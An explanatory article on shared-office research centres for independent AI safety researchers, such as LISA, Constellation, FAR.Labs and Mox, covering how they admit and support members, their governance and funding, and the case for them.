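# Shared-office research centres for independent AI safety researchers

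## What a shared-office research centre is

A shared-office research centre is a workspace that an organisation runs for people in one research field, who keep their own employers, funders and projects. They may work for a charity, a start-up or a university, or have no employer. AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, has had such centres since 2021. The main ones have been the Lightcone Offices, Constellation and FAR.Labs in Berkeley, California; the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA); and Mox in San Francisco. The Lightcone Offices closed in March 2023, and the other four are open as of October 2026.

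The centres exist partly for independent researchers, who work on a grant, savings or a short contract rather than in a post at a laboratory or university. Many first go through a training programme, a course or fellowship of some weeks or months that prepares people for AI safety work. Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, announcing LISA, pointed out that strong graduates of these programmes, and of relevant PhDs, often struggle to find a job because the field has so few. Someone in that position may win a grant and carry on alone. The grant covers living costs, but it does not provide a desk, a colleague who can find flaws in an argument, or a legal entity that can receive the money. Other people are independent because of what they want to study. Many research agendas (lines of research with their own central question and methods) have no team at any of the large laboratories, the companies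 that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

### What a centre controls

The staff of a shared-office research centre run the building, choose whom to admit, and provide desks, meeting rooms, usually meals, talks and some administrative help. They do not normally pay the people who work there or set their research. Residents have long-term access to the desks, while visitors come for days or weeks. If two residents hold opposite views about what AI safety needs, the centre does not have to settle the matter. It still has real power, since it can decline to let someone stay. Fox and colleagues planned to review the impact of LISA's residents routinely, to check that LISA was still the best place to support their work.

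Lone researchers can be a minority in these offices. In late 2023, FAR.Labs, run by the non-profit FAR AI (now written FAR.AI), drew most of its roughly 30 members from four "anchor organizations". An anchor organisation takes a large, steady share of a centre's desks, which gives the centre dependable income and occupancy. FAR AI also hosted several independent researchers, but was open about giving organisations priority. In early 2025, the individuals at LISA had ties to more than 50 other organisations and universities, according to its advertisement for a chief executive, so many of them presumably had an employer or a university and worked away from it.

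Two services make the distinction between housing researchers and employing them less clear. Under fiscal sponsorship, a registered charity receives and administers money for a project that has no legal entity of its own. The charity keeps the accounts and pays the project's bills, commonly keeping a percentage of the grant as a fee, so the researcher doesn't have to found a non-profit to accept one grant. An employer of record formally employs a person, signing the contract and handling payroll and tax, while someone else directs the work. Fox and colleagues listed both services as "upcoming" at LISA.

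A centre could be the employer of record for some residents and still have no say in their research, so the definition has to depend on who directs the work. LISA's founders also planned annual research fellowships, whose holders would attend biweekly meetings with LISA's research director for critique and mentorship and report on their progress every three months. For those few people, the centre would do much of what a research manager does, which makes the distinction less clear.

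### How it differs from its neighbours

A commercial coworking office rents to almost anyone who can pay, while a shared-office research centre selects people by field. Fox and colleagues thought ordinary offices were a poor fit for AI safety work because some research conversations raise security concerns, and because researchers may need help setting up a software package or want someone to criticise a new idea about interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a trained AI model). Choosing people this way makes such help likely, but it also means turning away paying customers. Mox, for example, wants to keep choosing tenants for its private offices by fit rather than renting them at the market rate.

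A research institute employs its researchers and gives them common priorities. For example, GovAI studies how companies and governments should manage AI. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it ended 2025 with 40 full-time staff, had set up teams for risk management and threat modelling, and had a list of topics for each workstream in 2026. A shared-office centre could not publish such a list for its residents. But an institute with spare desks can quite easily become more like a shared-office centre. GovAI moved its UK office from Oxford to King's Cross in London in April 2025, tried offering co-working space there, and expects to run the office as a hub for visitors.

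Training programmes run for a fixed period and have a set task. LASR Labs, a 13-week London programme, puts participants in teams of three or four under an experienced researcher, and each team writes a paper. It pays every participant £11,000 towards living costs. ARENA, also in London, teaches the machine-learning engineering that AI safety research requires, and MATS, perhaps the best known, pairs newcomers with established researchers as mentors. Programmes like these need office space for part of the year, which makes them natural tenants for a shared-office centre. LASR Labs runs inside LISA, which tries to attract other programmes by offering workstations, lunchtime talks and a weekly breakfast club. Participants work among longer-term residents and leave when their course ends.

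According to Constellation's *Program Coordinator*, a job advertisement online in February 2026, a centre differs from a conference or summit because it operates continuously, which gives relationships time to develop. Constellation also holds a weekly seminar series. Mox is the centre most like an event venue. It hosted 377 events in about a year, and many attendees had no desk there.

None of the open centres is a pure case, and the mixtures differ a good deal:

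- FAR.AI runs its own research beside FAR.Labs. It also makes grants to academics and independent researchers, as FAR.AI's *Programs* sets out, from a $12 million grant by Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker whose name was Open Philanthropy until late 2025 and which has funded several of the centres.
- Constellation runs the Astra Fellowship, which pairs newer researchers with senior advisers, a visiting fellowship of three to six months for people already doing safety research full-time, and an incubator for new organisations. The same Constellation team that looks after Astra also supports the Anthropic Fellows Program and the OpenAI Fellowship, so the staff of an independent centre help with the fellowships of two large laboratories.
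- Mox developed a fellowship of its own, an eight-week programme for 12 video makers who explain AI safety to the public.

It is probably more accurate to treat the shared office as one activity that these organisations carry on, in different proportions, alongside others.

### The main centres

Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that runs the forum LessWrong, operated the Lightcone Offices in Berkeley from August 2021 to March 2023. It closed them largely because its leaders had come to doubt the value of what the offices were helping to grow.

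**Constellation**, also in Berkeley, overlapped with the Lightcone Offices and stayed open after they closed. It is a project of the Constellation Institute, a US charity whose interim chief executive is Nicole Ross. The project's stated aims are much broader than office space: finding people for important roles, helping founders start organisations, helping existing ones grow, and bringing the field together. The workspace's users come from dozens of AI safety organisations across non-profits, universities, companies and government.

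**FAR.Labs** opened in downtown Berkeley in March 2023, the same month the Lightcone Offices closed. Once the office, food and equipment were in place, FAR AI invited applications. It hoped to add one to three organisations and perhaps a handful of independents, for a total of 40 to 50 members. The invitation covered technical research, governance work and support for the field, such as advocacy and fundraising.

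**LISA** opened in London in September 2023. Its founders chose the city because it was close to the British government and had researchers who could not or would not move to California because of visas, partners or family. They also claimed that London was the only city outside the San Francisco Bay Area where all the major AI laboratories had offices. LISA registered as a charity on 14 January 2025, according to the Charity Commission's *SAFE AI LONDON LTD* entry, which uses its legal name. At about that time it had five full-time staff and had never had a chief executive; an operations director and a research director led it together. The people behind the various centres know each other well. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and Ryan Kidd, one of LISA's founding team, both sit on LISA's board, according to the Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD* list.

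LISA's early tenants included Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, BlueDot Impact, which teaches online courses on AI safety, and Leap Labs, a small research company. ARENA still lists Apollo and BlueDot for 2026, along with IAPS, a policy institute. Apollo may now be as much a neighbour as a tenant, since its job advertisement *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, online in October 2025, described its London building as one it shares with LISA's offices. LISA also hosts temporary programmes. ARENA's ninth course was due to run there from 5 October to 6 November 2026, and LASR Labs scheduled its summer cohort there until 16 October, so the two were due to overlap for almost two weeks.

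**Mox** opened in San Francisco in February 2025 and has grown to four floors, with 40,000 square feet and room for more than 300 desks. It has the widest remit of the five. Besides hosting AI safety work, it is the city's main meeting place for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Its first-year tenants included an animal-welfare group, a company building what Mox calls "a preschool for robots" and, subject to a visa, BlueDot Impact, which was already at LISA. Teams from 19 partner organisations can drop in free of charge under a guest scheme.

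Smaller places exist outside these cities. Fox and colleagues counted Trajan House in Oxford among LISA's counterparts. OAISI, a group of students and researchers in Oxford, announced a two-week AI safety bootcamp at Trajan House from 28 June to 10 July 2026 (*Apply for ARBOx4*).

| Centre | City | Opened | Operator | Latest dated headcount | Who works there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Offices | Berkeley | August 2021 | Lightcone Infrastructure | Closed March 2023 | AI safety researchers and people in related work |
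| Constellation | Berkeley | By early 2023 | Constellation Institute | Over 200 people a week (April 2026) | Staff of dozens of organisations, fellows, visitors |
| FAR.Labs | Berkeley | March 2023 | FAR.AI | About 30 members (late 2023) | Mostly anchor organisations, some independents |
| LISA | London | September 2023 | Safe AI London Ltd, a charity | No total; individuals tied to more than 50 outside bodies (early 2025) | Resident organisations, training programmes, individuals |
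| Mox | San Francisco | February 2025 | Mox | 183 active members; 50 to 80 people on a typical day (early 2026) | Individual members, small organisations, fellowships, guests |

These headcounts measure different things, so they are a poor basis for ranking the centres. At Mox, the number of people in the building on a typical coworking day is between about a quarter and a little under half the number of active members, and some of those people may be guests. A weekly count like Constellation's falls between a daily count and a membership count, because it counts someone who comes in for one afternoon the same as someone who comes in every day.

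Constellation's own figures also differ. The advertisement online in February 2026 put the workspace's weekly attendance at over 250 people, while Constellation's *Research Program Coordinator*, online that April and otherwise worded almost identically, put it at over 200. Attendance may have fallen, or one advertisement may have reused older text; neither gives the date it was written. The best estimate an outsider can make is about "somewhat over 200 a week", not counting the hundreds of other researchers who, according to Constellation, come for shorter visits.

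## How the centres choose and support their members

In early 2023 Hoagy Cunningham was doing independent research for the first time, on a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, and working in the British Library. He recalled in LISA's *Testimonials Individual Researchers* that he could get through a day's work there, but couldn't stay late or come in at weekends. He also hardly spoke to anyone, which made it easy to spend weeks making no real progress. Around April he started going to an office in Moorgate, in the City of London, that housed a group of MATS participants and was the forerunner of LISA.

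Cunningham got his desk before LISA opened under that name. A year later, a researcher in his position would have had to apply and might not have been accepted.

### Getting in

Fox and colleagues wanted members whose work fitted LISA's mission, who were already competent researchers and who would suit the office's culture. Culture seems to have meant mainly humility and curiosity about ideas, since they looked for evidence of both. They would ask for references from MATS mentors, PhD supervisors or employers in industry. With few exceptions, they would accept as residents only people who had already done good AI safety research or had a convincing reference.

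Newcomers seldom have much of a research record, so the reference could decide whether they were admitted. Former MATS participants had an advantage. According to a funding proposal from LISA, four of the six people on its founding team had worked for MATS, two of them as co-directors. A self-taught researcher with no mentor or supervisor would have had more trouble, though they probably had the most to gain from sharing an office. This was at least partly deliberate. Fox and colleagues thought that people working alone were less productive, so most support should go to researchers who already had mentors or collaborators, or whose record was so good that they would do well once they met some.

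LISA's research director, its operations director and an advisory board decided on applications. The board's five members came from organisations that already used the office: Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, Jessica Rumbelow of Leap Labs, Callum McDougall of ARENA, Henry Sleight of MATS and Jamie Bernardi, presumably for BlueDot Impact. It makes sense to consult tenants, since they share the office with whoever is admitted. But board members who might later hire the people they admit could favour applicants who would be useful to them. Rumbelow wrote in LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations* that Leap Labs' first full-time research hire was an ARENA graduate she had first met in the office. An applicant whose agenda interested no tenant would also have no obvious supporter on the board. It is hard to tell from outside whether either problem occurred.

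LISA seems at first to have offered four kinds of membership. By December 2025, LISA's *Membership overview* described only two.

| Type of LISA membership | What the member got | Still on offer in December 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliate | Talks, workshops and other events | Not listed |
| Visiting | Communal areas, the online chat group, coworking space to reserve | Yes |
| Resident | A desk at any hour, meals, meeting rooms | Not listed |
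| Organisation | Fixed and shared desks for its staff, private offices if any are free, the right to run events and programmes | Yes |

The change matters for independent researchers because one of the two types no longer listed, resident membership, gave individuals long-term use of a desk. Individuals can still join, but LISA designed the visiting membership partly for people whose main workplace is elsewhere, while staff of member organisations reserve desks "with resident privileges". A lone researcher who wants to come in every day can probably still do so by taking a hot desk, which LISA has sold by the day, week or month, but hot desks are first come, first served. The guaranteed places are in private offices and dedicated areas, which LISA recommends mainly to organisations and programmes.

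Constellation relies more on people it already knows. According to its *Programs* page, it gives ongoing access to established individuals and organisations in its network whose work fits its mission and benefits from being near other members. A stranger would struggle to meet that condition, so most newcomers probably enter through a fixed-term programme such as the Visiting Fellowship. Alex Mallen took that fellowship and then got a job at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He thinks he probably wouldn't have moved to Berkeley for the long term without the fellowship. Constellation has since added the Generator Residency, a three-month programme for generalists, whose skills are not confined to research. It also allows short visits, including by experienced professionals from other industries who are interested in contributing to the field.

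Mox has much broader conditions. It wants to support people who expect AI to transform the world, have a definite idea of what a good outcome would be, and are working on a project that could credibly help bring it about. Someone could meet all three conditions without having written a paper. Mox is choosier about who gets its private offices; it had 15 in its first year. Its guest programme accepts anyone employed by a partner organisation, so Mox doesn't need to assess guests individually. The partners include GovAI, Redwood Research, MATS and FAR.AI, and 144 people used the programme in the first year. Mox looks like the easiest of the open centres to join for a researcher with a small grant and no referee. For the same reason, a funder can probably learn less about a person's research from membership of Mox than it could from residence at LISA.

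### Working there, and leaving

At FAR.Labs, a manager gives new members a tour, runs their onboarding, maintains a handbook and sets the rules for after-hours access, according to FAR.AI's 2025 job advertisement, *Co-working Space Manager*. At LISA, lunch is at 12.30 and dinner at 6 on weekdays. Sohaib Imran, who was at Lancaster University but working remotely, remembered lunchtime talks on Tuesdays and Thursdays, where he could meet senior researchers in a friendly setting. He also got more done near colleagues because their presence gave him a "helpful illusion of accountability", although they weren't supervising him.

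Cunningham's first weeks in Moorgate went unusually well. People in the office were discussing *Toy Models of Superposition*, a paper on how a neural network can represent more concepts than it has neurons. He worked on the ideas by himself and with a colleague, then emailed his thoughts to another researcher, who directed him to Lee Sharkey. Sharkey had already made progress with sparse autoencoders, a method for separating a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret, but he had no time to continue. Cunningham took up the work, Sharkey became his MATS mentor, and their work that summer led to a paper. Anthropic then offered Cunningham a full-time job. He found Sharkey through email, so the office contributed mainly the early conversations about superposition.

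LISA hopes for departures like Cunningham's. Fox and colleagues counted a job in industry as a success for the centre, and said that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Safety Institute and several universities had already hired residents. Stays have no fixed end date, and residents who don't leave for a new job usually leave because their grant runs out or they prefer to work elsewhere. LISA has invited people who can't afford a desk to ask for a lower rate, so residents whose grants end may not have to leave immediately.

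LISA also reserves the right to withdraw membership "in its complete discretion", including from individual employees of member organisations and participants in visiting programmes. It could therefore exclude one member of Apollo's staff while Apollo kept its desks. This power is useful if someone harasses a colleague or leaks a confidential result, but it gives residents much less security than ordinary employees have. Hot-desk users are in a particularly weak position because they have no long lease.

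### What the services are for

A desk with a monitor, available at any hour, solves the simplest of Cunningham's problems at the library. The all-hours access also helps people who work with colleagues in California, where the working day starts in the London evening. Visiting researchers can use a desk for a two-week trip without signing a lease.

Private rooms matter more in these offices than in most, because tenants may have secrets from one another. LISA's early users included remote staff of Anthropic and Conjecture, another AI company, as well as Apollo, which was a partner of the UK AI Safety Institute. Someone describing a weakness in a company's model might be overheard by one of its employees. Member organisations can rent a private office, while individuals depend on meeting rooms and phone booths. LISA gives hosted programmes credits for these rooms and booths, presumably to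 stop people from occupying them all day.

Catered meals save members the time of shopping for food or ordering it. Hobbhahn credited LISA with sparing Apollo that work and some of the trouble of getting equipment. LISA also provides meals so that people eat together. It urges the staff and participants of visiting programmes to join the rest of the office at lunch and dinner, and says that members value the conversation. Mox handles daily catering for the programmes it hosts, along with cleaning, supplies and technical problems.

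Researchers from abroad need permission to stay and somewhere to live, often for a period too short for an ordinary tenancy. Fox and colleagues said that LISA provided immigration and accommodation support, and did not mark either as a future service, but they gave no details. Advice on which visa to apply for would help, but it is much less than sponsoring the visa, which makes an organisation answerable to the government for the person it brings in.

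Talks and feedback give people who would otherwise work alone someone to notice their mistakes, which money can't easily provide. Early speakers at LISA included Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Recent events have been more varied, including a talk on automating research into AI control (ways of using an AI system safely even if it is untrustworthy), two hackathons with BlueDot Impact and a conversation with the philosopher Will MacAskill. LISA also held a dinner for 30 fellows from two Cambridge programmes, and recommended the dinner to anyone with a problem that could use a new perspective. According to the event page, *Dine & Align*, 61 people went.

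Feedback can also be less formal. Joseph Miller, a research engineer at FAR AI, was studying a paper by Arthur Conmy so that he could build on it. He recalled in LISA's *Testimonials Visiting Researchers* that he could ask Conmy questions in person while visiting the office. Organisations also use these contacts. When BlueDot Impact was short of teachers for workshops with the British government, it found more through the office at the last minute. Rumbelow valued the way members could refer one another to people in government and at other laboratories. All these accounts come from people whom LISA asked for testimonials, so they show the services at their best, although one anonymous contributor complained that high fees were keeping people away.

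### Grants, contracts and visas

None of the services described so far helps a team that cannot receive its own funding. For example, two people might finish a training programme in London and win £120,000 for a year's research, but have no company, shared bank account or employer.

Two researchers without a sponsor can ask the funder to pay them personally, at £60,000 each. Each then has to work out their own tax and set money aside for it. They also have to decide who pays for computing time, which may cost thousands of pounds, and what happens to the second half of the grant if one of them takes a job partway through. Neither has sick pay or an employer's pension. Some funders pay individuals only for living costs, or not at all.

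The pair could instead set up an organisation, but they would need to register a company, appoint directors, open a bank account, keep books and run a payroll for just two people. If the funder would give only to a charity, they would also have to register as one. LISA became a registered charity almost 19 months after its company was founded in June 2023, well after a one-year project would have ended. LISA may not have applied straight away, though, so this doesn't show how long registration normally takes.

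With a fiscal sponsor, the charity signs the grant agreement and receives the £120,000. If it charges an illustrative 8 per cent, it keeps £9,600 and holds the other £110,400 for the project. The two researchers send their bills to the charity, which pays the bills and reports the spending to the funder. The researchers can start work as soon as the charity agrees to take them on, and they still choose their own research questions. They give up some freedom because the sponsor is legally responsible for the money and must refuse to spend it outside its charitable purposes. They also have to wait if the sponsor is slow to pay.

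The sponsor doesn't automatically become their employer. To receive salaries, they need employment contracts from the sponsor or a separate employer of record, and the employer's taxes and pension contributions come out of the same £110,400. This explains why Fox and colleagues listed sponsorship and employment as two services. A team could easily need both, and a desk at LISA wouldn't provide either of them.

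The Safe AI Forum, which runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, began as a fiscally sponsored project at FAR.AI and had become an independent non-profit by May 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). Sponsorship let the project operate before it had an organisation of its own. However, the project focused on international cooperation and had a substantial programme of events, so its success doesn't show that FAR.AI would sponsor any pair of researchers who asked. For people who do want to found an organisation, Constellation's incubator provides four months of funding and operational support.

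LISA probably never made the two services that Fox and colleagues called "upcoming" part of its regular offer. It was not a registered charity before January 2025, so it could not have sponsored researchers as one until then. When LISA advertised for a chief executive soon afterwards, it called the coworking space its primary project and mentioned neither service, and its later offers to members and training programmes don't include them either. LISA may have helped a few people privately, but a researcher who moved there to get a sponsor would have taken a considerable risk.

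LISA's planned research fellowships most likely never began. It had budgeted for ten fellows, at about $100,000 each, but only in the largest of the three budgets it put to donors. In early 2025 it named six programmes that used its office, including Pivotal Research, Catalyze Impact, ARENA and LASR Labs, but other organisations ran all six. LISA's new chief executive would have "scope to develop new programmes". *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025), a grant record from Good Ventures, the foundation that funds many of Coefficient Giving's grants, describes support for the London community and for infrastructure but does not mention fellows.

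Mox wants to help independent researchers get into the United States. An ordinary work visa requires an American employer, which they don't have. Mox's planned Global Expert Fellowship would use the J-1, a visa for people on approved exchange programmes, to host researchers, specialists in other subjects and people who build things. Mox says that it can meet the State Department's requirements for such exchanges and that many other organisations can't. It called the fellowship the most valuable thing it could achieve in 2026. It had promised to guarantee the programme once it raised $450,000, and it reached that sum on 16 March. The fellowship was still a plan when Mox described it, so it should be grouped with LISA's "upcoming" services until the first fellows arrive. It has a better chance of happening than they had, because its running costs are mostly staff time that Mox has already funded.

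### Who runs a centre

Two people led LISA at its founding. Mike Brozowski, the operations director, had managed MATS's operations in London and before that worked for financial technology firms. James Fox, the research director, oversaw research priorities while finishing an Oxford doctorate on technical AI safety. Two other paid staff looked after the building and its daily operations. Fox was the only one of the four who worked mainly on research, and his role did not include directing most residents' work.

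Much of the work resembles running a hotel. In late 2024, LISA sought a front-of-house coordinator to be in the building from 10 in the morning until 7 in the evening, with experience in places such as hotel receptions and members' clubs. According to Constellation's *Site Operations Lead*, the centre, which occupies four floors in Berkeley, has employed porters to restock snacks and clear dishes, under a manager who also buys furniture, hires contractors and monitors use of the desks and meeting rooms. A separate team runs its programmes. In 2025, FAR.Labs had a community manager and was seeking a coworking manager for a space with over 40 users. Mox had a team of five, or one employee for about 37 members, and hosted an average of seven events a week. Outside groups organised some of those events, which helped keep the workload manageable.

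On 25 July 2024, LISA's company adopted new articles (its internal constitution), and Fox, Brozowski and a third founder, Christian Smith, resigned as directors. The resignations appear in the company's record on Endole, a business-data site. Fox and Brozowski kept their salaried jobs running the office. Trustees of English charities normally serve unpaid, so resigning was a natural step before registering as a charity, at least for those two.

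Since becoming a charity, LISA has had to use its money for the purposes in its articles. The main purpose in its Charity Commission entry is to advance education in AI safety for the public benefit, which includes supporting research and publishing useful results. LISA can offer a researcher a cheap desk on those grounds, but it would find it harder to justify one for someone who kept all the results for a private company.

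By May 2026 six trustees, chaired by the senior barrister Charles Ciumei, had ultimate responsibility for the charity. The Charity Commission's list of trustees included none of the five original advisory board members, but it did include Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, whose extension programme has used the office. Tenants have had a say in admissions and have met the staff frequently, but the trustees can overrule them, so LISA's description of itself in late 2024 as led by its members seems too strong. A large tenant's main power is probably that the centre would lose its rent if it left, whereas the departure of one independent researcher on a hot desk would have little effect. FAR.Labs is run by a research institute with more than 30 staff, which shares the office with its tenants.

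### Living with training programmes

A visiting training programme can add many people to an office at once. The largest that Mox hosted in its first year, a fellowship on using AI to improve human reasoning, had 30 fellows. Mox also hosted 17 fellows from PIBBSS, which brings people from other disciplines into AI safety, and two groups of start-ups from the Seldon Lab accelerator. LISA hosts a steadier succession of programmes, and LASR Labs has already said that its winter 2027 participants will work there full-time.

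The organisers get a working office without having to set one up for just three months. Sleight wrote that the fourth round of MATS's extension would have been impossible without LISA, since MATS had only one member of staff in London. LISA's members came to the participants' presentations and asked useful questions. ARENA's second course shared an office with MATS, and according to McDougall, the talks and discussions helped its students form their own views about the field. Several of them later went to work for organisations in or near the office, including Apollo and Leap Labs.

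Programmes have more mixed effects on residents. They meet possible recruits and collaborators, and have a new audience for their ideas every few months. They also have to answer beginners' questions, learn a new set of names and compete for the phone booths. LISA usually recommends a dedicated area for programmes. This keeps the hot desks available but could leave participants sitting mainly with one another, which may be why LISA is so keen for them to come to lunch.

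## The case for the centres

The argument for shared-office research centres is mostly about who does AI safety research and what they need to do it well. Fox and colleagues set out much of it when they announced LISA, and grantmakers and other founders have added to it since. Its strongest form has five premises.

1. AI safety has no settled methods, so people should try many research agendas. Fox and colleagues called the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers have no agreed framework for the problem, and thought that the most useful agendas might not exist yet. The field's history gives this some support. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) shows new directions piling up on top of older ones between 2021 and 2024, among them AI control and model organisms (models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study them). Old directions seldom die; they fade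 into the background or merge with others. A field that knew which methods worked would probably have dropped more of the rest.

2. Large laboratories and universities leave many agendas without enough people. According to Fox and colleagues, almost every agenda is short of money and attention, including those that companies, universities and governments have taken up. Universities have traditionally done most of the fundamental research that benefits the public, but Fox and colleagues thought that AI was advancing too fast for universities to do everything the problem required.

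3. Training programmes produce more capable people than existing organisations hire. The best graduates also have good offers outside AI safety, so the field may lose people it has already paid to train.

4. People who work alone do worse than people with colleagues. They have nobody to keep up their motivation or challenge their ideas, and without a network they struggle to find a co-founder or a first employee.

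5. A shared centre supplies colleagues and administration more cheaply than each person or team could. A visiting speaker gives up the same hour for five listeners as for sixty, and a new organisation is usually too obscure to attract good speakers by itself. Possible conversations also multiply faster than people do: twelve separate offices of five contain 120 pairs of colleagues, while one office of sixty contains 1,770. Most of those pairs will have little to discuss, but a researcher may need only two or three good ones.

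No single tenant gains enough from such an office to build it for everyone else. In early 2025 Austin Chen, the founder of Mox, asked leaders at Constellation, FAR.Labs and Coefficient Giving why the AI safety hubs were all in Berkeley when so much important AI work happened in San Francisco. They agreed that a San Francisco hub made sense, but hoped somebody else would start one.

If all five premises hold, a donor should get more good research by paying for a centre than by dividing the same money among its residents. This depends heavily on how much residents benefit from having colleagues. A donor who accepted only that the field needs more agendas and that it has people to spare could pay for university posts instead.

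Universities also do more of this work than LISA's argument suggests. Most recent AI safety papers come from people with no visible tie to the field's organisations and funders, and many of them presumably work at universities. The large laboratories have widened their interests too. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) listed economists and philosophers who had moved from universities to Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median for American professors in those subjects. Chen himself wondered whether most of the interesting work in San Francisco happened inside the laboratories, in which case fewer people would need a shared office.

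This weakens the second premise but doesn't refute it. Even with hundreds of new papers a year, a particular agenda can have nobody working on it, and Hashim worried that the companies were absorbing the outsiders best placed to criticise them. People who want to stay outside the companies need somewhere to work, though it doesn't have to be a shared office.

### The gap after training

Fox and colleagues divided the career path into phases, from a motivated and talented newcomer to a researcher whose work has a large effect. They aimed LISA at the step between phases 3 and 4, roughly between finishing a training programme and producing important research. They thought talented people would find this step hard to manage alone.

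Someone at this point may have one decent paper and a mentor who thinks well of them, but their stipend has stopped and they have no employer. LISA says a centre gives them colleagues and a place to work until they find a job, found an organisation or succeed with their own research. A centre makes most sense if good people are waiting for jobs that don't yet exist.

Far more people now reach this step. AI safety fellowships were on course to produce perhaps 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. MATS (2026) announced its first autumn cohort that year as it moved to three fellowships a year, with a stipend of $5,000 a month plus housing, meals and travel. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) puts the field at about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 of the 1,100 did technical work. One commenter thought this count was probably far too low, though it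 may also overcount safety staff at some organisations. Even if the true number were twice as high, the 2026 fellowship graduates would roughly equal the field's existing workforce.

That comparison exaggerates the surplus, because the same person can graduate more than once. Chris looked up 647 participants and alumni of nine late-stage fellowships (those that could lead directly to a job) and found that 139 had done at least one other. Seventy-two (11.1 per cent of the total) had done another afterwards. That share was 20.2 per cent for the ERA fellowship and 6.9 per cent for MATS.

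A second fellowship may mean that the first didn't lead to a job. It may also mean, as one commenter suggested, that some people need six months of money and mentoring to change careers while others need three. The true share of fellows who do a second is probably higher than 11 per cent, since Chris included people still on a fellowship, who had not yet had a chance to start another.

Chris quickly sorted the same profiles and estimated that about 80 per cent of alumni had stayed in AI safety, which is evidence against a large number of stranded graduates. But Chris had no formal definition of working in AI safety, so the estimate may not separate people with permanent jobs from people living on six-month grants, who are the ones in LISA's gap.

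In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and their answers suggest why jobs remain hard to get. MATS found that technical organisations lacked senior people who could supervise juniors. An organisation might have money for three more researchers and still hire nobody, because each senior researcher can mentor only a few people before the quality drops. Employers therefore wanted people who needed very little supervision. They trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a reference from a colleague they knew, more than an interview or a publication.

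MATS called this a synthesis of impressions, and it relies on donors who want more people trained. But a shortage of supervisors is an awkward finding for an organisation that trains juniors, which makes it a little more believable. At least some applicants still face the difficulty. In late 2026, Garg described in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* several months of applying for AI safety positions, mostly without success.

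### Money has become less scarce

Competition for grants grew worse for a while after Fox and colleagues wrote. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi (2025) recalled struggling to find worthy applicants as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021. By 2025 there were more good applications than in any of his earlier rounds, and many of the projects were becoming too large for the fund to support.

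The situation changed quickly in 2026. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) came from a project for MATS that tried to find every AI safety organisation and work out its headcount and spending. It describes the spring of 2026 as "just before the incoming flood of 2026 funding". MATS was expected to publish the full results later that year, which should give a much better idea of how many jobs exist.

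Some of the money is already available. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which funds projects that bring people into the field, gave away over $150 million in 2025. Asya, a member of that team, named LISA and Constellation among its biggest grantees. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered another $20 million to $40 million in its 2026 round, according to Shapira's *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (2026). By September Coefficient Giving had also launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to found AI safety organisations. It offered up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, with more for exceptional teams, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*.

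The largest sums are still promises or forecasts. When Anthropic listed on the stock market in autumn 2026, its seven co-founders' pledge to give away 80 per cent of their shares was worth $112 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Earlier that year, when Anthropic's valuation was much lower, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the same pledge at $37.8 billion, nearly ten times everything Coefficient Giving had ever given away. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projected before the listing that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI went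 public. That figure covers every cause, and much of the money may go to global health or animal welfare.

The new funding could also shrink before anyone spends it. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80 per cent of their value within two years. One person he consulted had got an estimate of 10 per cent from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspected that the field's established donors also had much of their wealth in AI, so a crash might reduce old and new funding together.

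For now, though, the third premise needs changing. In LISA's version, good people couldn't find work because there were too few posts. Donors can create posts within a year, but junior researchers take much longer to become able to supervise others. If MATS's interviewees are right, many graduates would still be without a job even if a lot of new money arrived.

Some employers told MATS that a three-month fellowship was too short to show whether a person could work independently. A resident who spends a year at a centre near possible employers gives them much longer to find out, and may leave with a reference they trust. Residents can also answer some of one another's questions that would otherwise go to a supervisor. But a senior researcher who has no time to mentor a new employee is unlikely to have time to mentor a resident.

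The kind of researcher in demand may change too. Organisations told MATS that they expected to need fewer junior staff for technical work within two to five years, because AI systems would do more of it. Most of the technical organisations expected people who could come up with new lines of research to become more valuable. This favours centres whose residents arrive with their own agendas over those whose residents mainly run experiments on other people's ideas.

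### How much worse is working alone?

Fox and colleagues gave no figures for their claim that people working alone are less productive, and the claim is hard to test. People who work alone are often people no team has hired, or people with unusual ideas that may take years to produce results, so they would look less productive than employees in a simple comparison even if working alone did no harm.

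Hoagy Cunningham's account is more useful because he worked on a grant both at the British Library, where he could lose weeks, and in the Moorgate office. Sohaib Imran also felt that he worked harder near colleagues. But LISA would have been unlikely to choose a testimonial from someone who had tried the office and happily gone back to working at home.

In 2023 Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team asked people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. The survey gives little evidence that the centres did. Of the 329 respondents, 60 per cent put a programme or organisation that the team funded among their top four influences, according to Asya. University groups came first, with 25 per cent. Fifteen people named Lightcone, but 12 named its forum, LessWrong, so very few could have meant its offices. Constellation doesn't appear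 in the published list, whose smallest entries have five mentions.

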